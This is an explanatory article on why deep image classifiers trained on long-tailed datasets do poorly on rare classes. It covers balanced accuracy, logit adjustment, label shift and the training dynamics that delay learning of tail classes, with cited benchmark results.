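# Why deep classifiers trained on long-tailed data fail on rare classes, and what this shows about generalisation

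## What is a long-tailed dataset, and what happens to a classifier trained on one?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers train it on examples labelled with the correct class, and these examples are seldom spread evenly across the classes. In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes hold most of the examples and many classes hold only a few each. The name comes from the shape of a bar chart of class sizes, sorted from largest to smallest, which drops steeply and then flattens into a long, low tail. Deep neural networks trained on these datasets do well on the common classes and badly on the rare ones.

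The skew often exists in the world itself. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, attribute it to some species being more abundant and easier to photograph than others. The rare classes are also often the ones people care about most. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, mention unusual medical findings and safety-critical failures.

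Let $n_y$ be the number of training examples in class $y$ and $n$ the number in the whole training set. The class prior $\pi_y = n_y/n$ is the share of examples that belong to class $y$. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Head classes have many training examples and tail classes have few, but there is no natural border between the two. Most researchers report results using the thresholds from *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019). "Many-shot" classes have more than 100 training images, "medium-shot" classes have 20 to 100, and "few-shot" classes have fewer than 20. *OSDTW* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts the sorted list of classes in half.

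The thresholds are based on the number of images in a class, not its share of the dataset. A class can be rare relative to the others and still have thousands of examples. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), uses this distinction to separate long-tailed learning from the wider study of class imbalance. It describes long-tailed problems as usually having many classes, with tail classes that are small in absolute as well as relative terms.

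### Three benchmark datasets

Most experiments on the subject use the same few image collections, including CIFAR-100-LT. It is derived from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made long-tailed versions by deleting training images so that class sizes fall exponentially. The test set is unchanged. Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, write the number of training images kept in class $i$ as $N_i = 500 \times \mu^i$. With $i$ running from 0 to 99, a $\mu$ near 0.955 gives an imbalance ratio of 100, and the class sizes fall from 500 to 5. Thirty-five classes are then many-shot, 35 medium-shot and 30 few-shot. The many-shot classes hold about four fifths of the remaining training images, and the few-shot classes together hold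 about 300.

Liu and colleagues similarly built ImageNet-LT from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Its class sizes follow a Pareto distribution (a power law) instead of an exponential curve.

The iNaturalist 2018 dataset is naturally long-tailed, so nobody had to delete images to make it so. It consists of photographs that users of the nature-recording site iNaturalist collected and verified. The organisers of FGVC5, a 2018 workshop on fine-grained image recognition, ran a competition on it. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 8,142 species, 437,513 training images and 24,426 validation images, and researchers usually test on the validation images. According to *CUE* (2026), the number of training images per species ranges from 2 to 1,000.

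| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | 100 | about 10,850 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 50 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 3 |

The artificial sets are better for finding causes. Every tail class in CIFAR-100-LT was once as large as the rest, so an experimenter can restore the deleted images, retrain and compare the results. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, did this to compare which image regions the two networks relied on. iNaturalist has no deleted images to restore, and a rare species may also be hard to classify for other reasons, such as looking like a common relative. It also has only three test images per species,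 so the measured accuracy for one species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, and only averages over many species mean much.

### How a classifier learns from such data

The networks in these experiments have two parts. The first part, with nearly all the parameters, turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $z$, the features. The second part is the final layer. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, write it as a linear map, with a weight vector $w_y$ and a bias $b_y$ for each class. These give each class a raw score, its logit:

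$$s_y = w_y \cdot z + b_y .$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A logit can be high because the features match the class's weights, or merely because the weights or the bias are large.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. The loss here is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

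Training aims to make the average of this loss over all $n$ examples small. Nothing in that average refers to classes, but one can regroup it by class:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_y \pi_y L_y ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $L_y$ is the mean loss within class $y$. Equal weight for every example is therefore unequal weight for the classes. In CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100, the largest class makes up about 4.6 per cent of the average and the smallest about 0.05 per cent, which also affects which prediction is best for an ambiguous image.

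Training minimises the loss by gradient descent. At each step the training program works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a single example, this pushes the correct class's logit up in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and each other logit down in proportion to the probability of its class. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples. *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses batches of 256, so one pass through CIFAR-100-LT takes 43 steps. At most five of those batches contain an image from the smallest class.

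### Why overall accuracy hides the failure

Suppose a test set has 990 images of one class and 10 of another. A program that outputs the common class for every image is right 99 per cent of the time. A classifier that is right on 95 per cent of the images in each class looks worse by this measure, even though it finds rare cases and the program never does, a problem known as the accuracy paradox.

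It has a simple source. If $a_y$ is the accuracy on class $y$, overall accuracy is $\sum_y \pi_y a_y$, with the priors of the test set as weights. A class with a prior of 0.01 can cost a classifier one percentage point at most, however badly it does there. Balanced accuracy replaces the priors with equal weights:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{y} a_y ,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The constant program now scores 50 per cent and the second classifier 95.

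On a balanced test set, which has the same number of images in each class, the two measures are equal, so papers in this field can report plain accuracy and still treat every class equally. As Wan and colleagues state, this setup assumes that training and test data differ in their class priors, but that the images within each class come from the same distribution. Such a change is usually called label shift.

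Whether to use balanced accuracy depends on what one values. If classes will appear in the same proportions in use as in training, and all mistakes are equally bad, overall accuracy is the right measure and neglecting the tail does little harm. Zhang and colleagues hold in their survey that metrics for long-tailed learning should treat each class equally. This is usually sensible for the kinds of rare class that Terven and colleagues have in mind.

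### What happens in practice

Chen and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent, for ResNet-32, a small image network, on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. The first results column is for plain cross-entropy training and the second is for their own best method.

| Class group | Plain cross-entropy | Chen and colleagues' method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot (over 100 images) | 65.2 | 67.3 | +2.1 |
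| Medium-shot (20 to 100) | 37.1 | 54.9 | +17.8 |
| Few-shot (under 20) | 9.1 | 34.9 | +25.8 |
| All classes | 38.3 | 53.2 | +14.9 |

After plain training, the network correctly classifies about 270 of the 3,000 few-shot test images. Random guessing would get 30 right, so the network has learned a little about these classes. Its low accuracy on them would be almost invisible in the overall score if the test set had the same class proportions as the training set. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training images gives an overall accuracy of a little under 60 per cent, of which the few-shot classes contribute about a quarter of a percentage point.

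Most of the gain on the tail in the second column comes from BCL, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues build on. BCL also trains the features by comparing examples with one another, and on its own it reaches 32.9 per cent on the few-shot classes. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from parameter values that gave good features for each group of classes, and they steer training towards solutions where small changes in the parameters barely change the loss. When they added both to plain cross-entropy instead, few-shot accuracy rose only from 9.1 to 9.7 per cent, while many-shot accuracy rose to 71.8 per cent.

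Accuracy also falls on rarer classes with other networks and datasets. On ImageNet-LT, Chu and colleagues list 70.4, 40.9 and 12.8 per cent for many-, medium- and few-shot classes with DeiT, a standard method for training a larger, more recent type of network. The decline is much smaller on iNaturalist 2018. Using plain cross-entropy and no pretraining, Zhu, Jin and colleagues obtained about 69 per cent on many-shot species and 59 per cent on few-shot species in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*. The same type of network reached only 15 per cent on the few-shot classes of CIFAR-100-LT. The two datasets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison (iNaturalist 2018 has forty times as many training images, for example), but having fewer than twenty examples evidently isn't enough on its own to reduce accuracy on a class to 10 or 15 per cent.

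### Two symptoms behind one number

A few-shot accuracy of 9 per cent can arise in two quite different ways, and test results alone cannot tell them apart.

The network may never have fitted the tail examples, in which case it misclassifies even the tail images it trained on. Kang and colleagues write that models trained on imbalanced data tend to under-fit the few-shot classes. Overall training accuracy, like overall test accuracy, will not reveal this, because a network could get every few-shot training image in CIFAR-100-LT wrong and still be right on 97 per cent of the training set.

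A network can also fit the tail examples and still fail on new ones. The generalisation gap, measured for each class, shows this failure as accuracy on training examples minus accuracy on new examples. Zhu and colleagues report worst-class accuracy for eight existing methods for long-tailed data. On ImageNet-LT, it was between 85 and 94 per cent in training and between 0 and 10 per cent on the test set. On CIFAR-100-LT, the ranges were 80 to 91 per cent and 0 to 8 per cent.

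If every class reached at least 94 per cent accuracy in training, the class with 10 per cent on the test set has a gap of at least 84 points, whether or not it was also the worst class in training. The 10 per cent figure will partly reflect bad luck, because it is the lowest of a thousand accuracies, each measured on 50 images. All eight methods also try to correct for imbalance or enrich the training data, and the comparison leaves out plain cross-entropy. It therefore shows that a classifier can fit a class in training and still fail on it at test time, but not how common this is under ordinary training.

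An explanation of one symptom may not explain the other. If the network has not fitted the tail examples, the problem lies in the loss or in the course of gradient descent, and training longer or giving those examples more weight could plausibly help. Once the network fits all of them (interpolation, which large networks can usually achieve), no training errors remain to correct. An explanation must then show why the rule the network found for five images does not extend to a sixth. A class may also change from one symptom to the other during training.

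### Scarcity, or a failure to use the data

The obvious explanation is that the tail classes have too little data. Wan and colleagues say scarcity is still the dominant challenge, and Chu and colleagues add the statistical point that estimates from few examples vary more from one sample to the next. The explanation must be at least partly right. If a class called "speedboat" has five training photographs and all of them show open sea, a rule that detects sea fits them as well as a rule that detects boats.

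The results of Chen and colleagues show that this cannot be the full explanation. Both columns of their table come from the same training images, with no outside data or pretrained model, yet few-shot accuracy rises from 9 to 35 per cent and many-shot accuracy does not fall. Unless the training recipes differ in some unrelated way, the information needed for that 26-point gain was already in the dataset, perhaps partly in the images of other classes, and plain training did not extract it.

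So part of the failure on rare classes can be fixed only with more examples of those classes, and part can be fixed by using the existing examples better. The gain from the best method to date gives only a lower bound on the second part. With that method, accuracy on the few-shot classes is 35 per cent, still 32 points below the many-shot classes. The remaining gap could be due entirely to having five images instead of 500, or a better method could narrow it further.

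## How much of the neglect does the training objective itself ask for?

Too little data and poor use of data both stop a network from learning what a rare class looks like. But even a classifier that has learned everything about the rare classes can neglect them. If it is trained only to minimise average error, it should assign doubtful cases to the common classes, because that guess is usually right. More data would not remove this part of the neglect.

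### Two goals, two best rules

Let $P(x \mid y)$ be the likelihood of input $x$ under class $y$, meaning how probable that input is among examples of the class. Bayes' rule turns it into the probability that $x$ belongs to $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_y\,P(x \mid y)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(x \mid j)} .$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to the likelihood $P(x \mid y)$ times the prior $\pi_y$. A classifier that predicts $y$ for $x$ is right with probability $P(y \mid x)$, so it makes the fewest errors overall by picking the class with the largest $\pi_y P(x \mid y)$.

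The rule that maximises balanced accuracy does not depend on the class priors $\pi_y$. The accuracy on class $y$ is the sum of $P(x \mid y)$ over the inputs that the classifier assigns to $y$. Balanced accuracy weights the $C$ classes equally, so assigning $x$ to class $y$ adds $P(x \mid y)/C$. The best choice is therefore the class with the largest $P(x \mid y)$, which is also the class with the largest $P(y \mid x)/\pi_y$.

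Cross-entropy training aims at the first rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the average loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal $P(y \mid x)$. The logits are then

$$s_y(x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all classes. In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, the largest class starts $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ ahead of the smallest (logarithms here are natural). An image has to be more than 100 times as likely under the smallest class before the network should prefer that class to the largest.

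### A perfect learner that misses nine rare cases in ten

Suppose the input is a single number. Values from the common class follow a normal distribution centred on −1, values from the rare class follow one centred on +1, and both have a variance of 1. The common class makes up 99 per cent of examples. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{rare})}{P(x \mid \text{common})} = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}} = e^{2x} .$$

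For the lowest ordinary error, the classifier should predict the rare class only if $e^{2x} > 99$, which means $x > \tfrac{1}{2}\log 99 \approx 2.30$. This threshold lies well beyond the centre of the rare class. An example at $x = 1$, the most typical value for a rare case, still has a 93 per cent chance of being a common one. For the lowest balanced error the condition is $e^{2x} > 1$, so the threshold is 0. Out of 10,000 examples, the two rules give these results:

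| | Threshold 2.30 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare examples found, out of 100 | 10 | 84 |
| Common examples misclassified, out of 9,900 | 5 | 1,571 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.05% | 84.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54.8% | 84.1% |

This classifier uses the exact form of both distributions, so neither column contains a learning error. Moving the threshold to 0 finds 74 more rare cases but also raises 1,566 more false alarms. That may be acceptable when screening for a dangerous disease but not when filtering spam.

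The effect depends heavily on how much the classes overlap. If the centres are at −3 and +3 instead, the threshold that minimises ordinary error is about 0.77, and the rule correctly classifies nearly 99 per cent of the rare class despite the same 99:1 mixture. The prior changes the prediction only when the input leaves the class in doubt. A person who knows the classes would probably have no such doubt about most photographs in these benchmarks. Where the prior greatly lowers an image classifier's tail accuracy, much of the doubt presumably comes from what the network has failed to learn about the images.

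### Logit adjustment

If the prior enters the logits as $\log \pi_y$, one can subtract it again. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, develop this old idea in two forms for deep networks. The first leaves training alone and changes only the prediction, which becomes the class with the largest

$$s_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y .$$

In theory, $\tau$ should be 1. With two classes, this correction is the same as moving the decision threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. In the example above, the rare class's score exceeds the common class's by $2x - \log 99$ before the correction and by $2x$ after it, so the threshold on $x$ moves from 2.30 to 0.

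The second form puts the prior into the loss during training:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_y + \tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + \tau\log\pi_j}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{j \neq y} \Big(\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau} e^{s_j - s_y}\Big] .$$

After training, the classifier predicts from $s_y$ alone. When $\tau = 1$ and the training image is from a rare class, a rival class with 100 times as many examples has its term in the sum multiplied by 100. Training therefore has to push the rare class's logit further above that rival's.

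Menon and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent for balanced error, meaning that whatever minimises the expected loss on the true distribution also minimises balanced error. When $\tau = 1$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy applied to $g_y = s_y + \log \pi_y$, so at its minimum $g_y$ equals $\log P(y \mid x)$ plus a term shared by all classes. Subtracting $\log \pi_y$ leaves $s_y = \log\big(P(y \mid x)/\pi_y\big)$ plus the shared term, so the largest $s_y$ belongs to the class with the highest likelihood. Several other losses that change the margins between classes are not consistent. Weighting each example by $1/\pi_y$ is consistent, but consistency alone does not guarantee that a method will work well on a finite dataset.

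Menon and colleagues measured balanced error, which is 100 per cent minus balanced accuracy. With $\tau = 1$, the after-training form reduced it from 61.6 to 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-100-LT, from 53.1 to 49.7 per cent on ImageNet-LT and from 38.7 to 34.0 per cent on iNaturalist 2018. The in-training form gave slightly lower errors of 56.1, 48.9 and 33.6 per cent.

A network's softmax outputs only estimate $P(y \mid x)$, and they are often overconfident. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the correction is unbiased only if the outputs match the true training probabilities, which no real network achieves. Adjusting $\tau$ can compensate for some of the mismatch. In Menon and colleagues' tests, tuning $\tau$ reduced the error from 22.6 to 19.1 per cent on CIFAR-10-LT, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100-LT, but by less than half a point on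 the other three datasets.

### Is it all label shift?

Given these results, one could object that poor accuracy on rare classes is not a failure of learning. Researchers train the network on a skewed dataset and test it on a balanced one, so it may have learned its training distribution well and then been tested on a different one. *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (Hong, Han and colleagues, 2020) and *Long-tailed Classification from a Bayesian-decision-theory Perspective* (2023) both formulate the problem this way, as label shift. On this view, poor tail accuracy results from the difference in class frequencies between training and test data, and logit adjustment fully corrects it.

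Hong and colleagues' own experiment supports the objection up to a point. They trained a network on ImageNet-LT and tested it on sets with different class proportions, from one with 50 times as many images of the commonest training class as of the rarest to one with that order reversed. They also tried a correction that subtracts the log of each training prior and adds the log of the test prior. Overall accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

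| Test set | No correction | Corrected for the test prior |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as training, ratio 50 | 66.3 | 66.6 |
| Balanced | 48.2 | 52.8 |
| Reversed order, ratio 50 | 27.9 | 49.0 |

When the test set resembles the training set, there is almost nothing to correct. From the first row to the last, the uncorrected network loses 38 points and the corrected one loses 18, so label shift accounts for roughly half of the drop. It cannot easily account for the rest, because if the classes were equally hard and the network had learned them equally well, reversing their order would make no difference once the priors were corrected.

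Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, reject the label-shift explanation, arguing that the disparity persists whatever the test distribution. Taken alone, that argument is weak, because accuracy on a class does not depend on how many test examples the class has. So the perfect learner with its threshold at 2.30 also finds 10 per cent of rare cases in any mixture.

Their comparison of training and test accuracy is better evidence. The perfect learner identifies 10 per cent of rare cases in both training and testing, because both sets come from the same distribution within each class. Label shift alone therefore creates no generalisation gap in any class. Yet Zhu, Raman and colleagues found that, after plain training on ImageNet-LT, accuracy on tail classes was nearly twice as high on training images as on test images, while accuracy on head classes was high on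 both.

### What is still wrong after the correction

Logit adjustment applied after training measures the prior's effect most cleanly, because it leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Zhu, Raman and colleagues report test accuracy by class group, in per cent, for networks with and without this adjustment. Places-LT is a long-tailed dataset of scene photographs with 365 classes.

| Dataset | Many-shot, before → after | Few-shot, before → after | Difference between the groups |
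|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 66.0 → 61.4 | 8.8 → 28.2 | 57 → 33 points |
| Places-LT | 38.5 → 36.1 | 3.5 → 17.9 | 35 → 18 points |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.3 → 69.3 | 60.0 → 69.8 | 15 → −1 points |

On iNaturalist, correcting for the class prior removes the entire accuracy gap between common and rare species. On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, it removes a little under half of the gap, partly by lowering accuracy on the common classes. The few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT are rare because images were deleted from them, so there is no obvious reason for them to be inherently 33 points harder.

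The correction helped much less on a more imbalanced dataset. Zhu, Raman and colleagues cut objects out of the photographs in LVIS, which has 1,203 object classes, giving each class between one and 50,550 training images. Applying the correction during training raised accuracy on the tail group from 0.3 to only 2.4 per cent, while accuracy on the head group was 43 per cent.

Perhaps the correction was merely the wrong size. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) tests one version of this idea by replacing the class frequencies with the prior that the trained network effectively holds, which is the average of its predicted probabilities. Applied to existing long-tailed methods, this added between 0.2 and 1.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. One can also make the correction stronger than the theory says. Zhu, Raman and colleagues did so on Places-LT with the in-training form, and recorded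 accuracy in both training and testing (in per cent, with gaps in points):

| Strength $\tau$ | Head: training | Head: test | Head: gap | Tail: training | Tail: test | Tail: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 84.2 | 35.5 | 49 | 82.7 | 20.4 | 62 |
| 1.3 | 82.0 | 34.9 | 47 | 85.0 | 24.7 | 60 |
| 1.6 | 76.9 | 31.2 | 46 | 87.3 | 29.4 | 58 |

At a strength of 1.1, the network fits the head and tail almost equally well in training, but its accuracy on new images is still 15 points lower for the tail. At 1.6 the test accuracies are nearly equal, but only because the network fits the tail better than the head in training. The tail's generalisation gap is 12 to 15 points wider than the head's at all six strengths tested, from 1.1 to 1.6. Average test accuracy over all classes peaks at 30.7 per cent at a strength of 1.3 and falls to 30.2 at 1.6. The head classes also generalise poorly here,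 losing more than 45 points between training and testing.

Jamal, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Class-Balanced Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from a Domain Adaptation Perspective*, had already suggested where such an error could come from. To estimate test error from training data, one has to weight each example by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability, and this ratio has two factors:

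$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)} = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)} \times \frac{P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y)} .$$

Corrections for class frequency adjust for the first factor and treat the second as equal to one. Jamal and colleagues accept this simplification for a class like "dog", which has many varied training photographs, but not for "king eider", a rare duck with few. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) raises the same doubt about the logit-adjusted loss.

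The training and test photographs of king eiders may well come from the same distribution, as the label-shift assumption requires, but a handful of training photographs represents that distribution badly. The classifier's estimate of $P(x \mid y)$ rests on those few photographs, and dividing out the prior does not correct any error in that estimate. The classifier can therefore still fail on king eiders when the assumption holds.

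A more recent method tries to estimate the likelihoods directly. In *BAPE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) scale each feature vector $z$ to length one and model each class as a cluster of directions on a sphere:

$$P(z \mid y) = \frac{e^{\kappa_y\,\mu_y \cdot z}}{A(\kappa_y)} .$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the central direction of the class, $\kappa_y$ measures how tightly its examples cluster around that direction, and $A$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The method estimates both parameters from each class's average feature vector and a prior that steadies the estimate, then applies Bayes' rule. On ImageNet-LT, it raised few-shot accuracy from 32.3 per cent with logit adjustment to 38.1 per cent, and overall accuracy from 55.1 to 56.7 per cent.

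Some of this gain may not come from the explicit Bayes rule, because BAPE also averages its predictions with those of a logit-adjusted classifier and trains on additional altered copies of each image. In an ablation (a test with one component removed) on CIFAR-100-LT, Du and colleagues removed the step that changes the values of $\kappa_y$ at test time to allow for differences between training and test features. Accuracy on the few-shot classes fell from 32.9 per cent to 28.0, below the 29.5 per cent for logit adjustment. The tail therefore benefited from a correction for the mismatch within classes, and explicit use of Bayes' rule was not enough by itself to improve on logit adjustment.

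Class size also does not fully predict which classes need help. In *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, Choi and Seo (2025) observe that a classifier can perform very differently on two rare classes of equal size. If one overlaps heavily with other rare classes, a correction based on size gives all of them a similar boost and barely helps to separate them. Choi and Seo extend the in-training correction to any chosen target prior, and their method raises the target prior of whichever class is currently performing worst.

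Evidence also suggests that plain training neglects the tail more than cross-entropy requires. At a minimum of that loss, the gradient with respect to each class's bias $b_y$ is zero, so the average probability the network gives a class over the training set must equal the class's prior. Zhu, Raman and colleagues measured these averages. For tail classes, they were 72 per cent below the priors on CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100 and 13 per cent below on ImageNet-LT. The prior alone cannot produce this shortfall, so it must come from something else in the training recipe, such as the usual penalty on large weights, or from stopping training before the network had finished fitting the tail.

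## Why are rare classes learned later than common ones?

Plain training may give tail classes low probabilities because it ends before the network has fitted them. Gradient descent fits rare classes later than common ones, often much later. This delay appears even in models simple enough to solve by hand.

### One parameter per class

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, start from a deliberately oversimplified problem. Each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$, whose correct value is zero, and its own loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w_k^2$. Training minimises the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the class prior $\pi_k$. The gradient for $w_k$ is then $\pi_k w_k$, so a step of size $\alpha$ multiplies $w_k$ by $1 - \alpha\pi_k$. After $t$ steps,

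$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)} .$$

If a common class has a prior of 0.1, a rare class has a prior of 0.0001, and the step size is 10, each step multiplies the common class's error by 0 and the rare class's error by 0.999. The common class's error therefore reaches zero in one step. The rare class's error takes about 693 steps to halve and about 4,600 to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value.

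A larger step size would speed up learning of the rare class, but the same step size applies to every parameter. Above a step size of 10, each step overshoots the common class's solution, and above 20, the common class's error grows. Even at 20, the rare class would need nearly 350 steps to halve its error.

Cross-entropy slows learning further because its gradient shrinks as the fit improves. Kunstner and colleagues analyse a dataset in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no input features. With very small steps, the loss on class $k$ after training time $t$ is proportional to $1/(\pi_k t)$. A class with a hundredth as many examples therefore takes a hundred times as long to reach the same loss. If real images behaved this way, the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100 would take a hundred times as long as the largest.

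Rare classes are learned later when the many examples of a common class resemble one another, because their gradients then add up. Photographs of one kind of object normally do resemble one another, or there would be nothing general to learn from them. Unequal class sizes alone do not cause the delay, as one of Kunstner and colleagues' counterexamples shows. If all the inputs in a long-tailed dataset are nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two examples have almost nothing in common, gradient descent fits every class quickly. Each example then affects the parameters in its own direction, and one from a common class has no more influence than one from a rare class.

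### When learning one class undoes another

In the one-parameter model, the rare class improves slowly but never gets worse. In a real network, the classes share parameters, and a training step that helps one class can harm another. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2023) shows when this happens with two classes.

Let $g_{\text{rare}}$ and $g_{\text{common}}$ be the gradients of the two classes' contributions to the loss. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta(g_{\text{rare}} + g_{\text{common}})$. For a small step, this changes the rare class's loss by about

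$$-\eta\, g_{\text{rare}} \cdot (g_{\text{rare}} + g_{\text{common}}) = -\eta\,\|g_{\text{rare}}\|^2\,(1 + C\cos\varphi), \qquad C = \frac{\|g_{\text{common}}\|}{\|g_{\text{rare}}\|},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The rare class's loss falls only if $1 + C\cos\varphi > 0$. If the gradients are equally long, $C = 1$ and the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training, however, $C$ is roughly the imbalance ratio, because each class's gradient is a sum over its examples. With $C = 60$, the cosine must be above $-1/60$, so the angle must be less than 91 degrees, barely more than perpendicular. For the common class the corresponding ratio is $1/60$, and its loss falls at any angle.

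Francazi and colleagues trained a network on two classes with an imbalance ratio of 60, computing each gradient from the whole training set. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy on the majority class rose to 100 per cent, while accuracy on the minority class fell to zero, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. They call this fall the minority initial drop. The minority class can start to improve only once the majority's gradient has shrunk enough, and they expect the time this takes to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio.

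To test this explanation, they divided each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two. With this per-class normalisation, the change in the rare class's loss becomes about $-\eta\,\|g_{\text{rare}}\|(1 + \cos\varphi)$, which is negative unless the gradients are exactly opposed. The initial drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the network had passed the best performance that plain gradient descent reached in the full 3,500.

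Practical training computes each gradient from a small batch, and there normalisation alone did not prevent the drop. Suppose a batch contains $m$ examples of a class. The gradient from those examples equals the full gradient $g$ for the class plus random noise of size $\|Z\|/\sqrt{m}$, where $\|Z\|$ is the size of the noise from a single example. The cosine of the angle between the batch gradient and the full gradient is then about

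$$1 - \frac{\|Z\|^2 \sin^2\theta}{2m\,\|g\|^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the noise and $g$. When $m$ is small, the step for that class points less accurately in the direction that would lower its loss. Normalising the step corrects its length but leaves its direction as noisy as before. On CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100, a random batch of 256 has on average about 12 images from the largest class and 0.1 from the smallest.

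When Francazi and colleagues filled every batch with equal numbers of examples from each class, the initial drop disappeared again. Small batches make the problem worse but do not create it, because the drop at 60:1 occurred without them, and Kunstner and colleagues also found that rare classes were learned slowly when they computed gradients from all the data.

The condition depends on the lengths of the gradients, which class size only partly determines. A class that is hard to learn can have a long gradient however many examples it has. The imbalance ratio is a reasonable guide to $C$ at the start of training but a poor one later, which limits any correction based only on counting examples.

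### The order in which distinctions appear

With more than two classes, a network has several distinctions to learn, and some involve only rare classes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) gives a model that predicts when a network learns each distinction. The model has two majority classes with $R$ examples each and two minority classes with one example each. It replaces the images and most of the network with a feature vector for each example, which training adjusts directly along with the final layer. This assumes that a large network could produce whatever features reduce the loss.

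The target is a matrix with one row per class and one column per example. Each column has a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere. Zhao and Thrampoulidis then subtract the column's average from each entry. Training minimises the squared difference between the resulting matrix and the logits.

A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Of the three patterns here, the strongest separates the two majority classes from each other, the next separates majority from minority classes, and the weakest separates the two minority classes. The square of each singular value is the average number of examples per class among the classes its pattern separates. For $R = 10$ these averages are 10, 5.5 and 1, so the singular values are 3.16, 2.35 and 1.

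If training starts from suitably aligned small parameters, the network learns each pattern independently. The fraction of pattern $i$ that it has learned by time $t$ is

$$a_i(t) = \frac{\varepsilon^2 G_i}{\sigma_i + \varepsilon^2 (G_i - 1)}, \qquad G_i = e^{2\sigma_i t},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value and $\varepsilon$ is the starting size of the parameters. This is an S-shaped curve. With very small starting parameters, a pattern stays near zero for a time proportional to $1/\sigma_i$ and then appears almost at once. The predicted learning times are therefore in the ratio 1 : 1.35 : 3.16.

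Zhao and Thrampoulidis compared the model with a small convolutional network trained on four digits from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Two digits had 100 training images each, and the other two had 10 each. Predicted times in the table are relative to the first row.

| Distinction | Singular value | Predicted time | Step in the MNIST run | Predicted time with re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
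| Between the two majority classes | 3.16 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Between majority and minority classes | 2.35 | 1.35 | 150 | 1.13 |
| Between the two minority classes | 1 | 3.16 | 183 | 1 |

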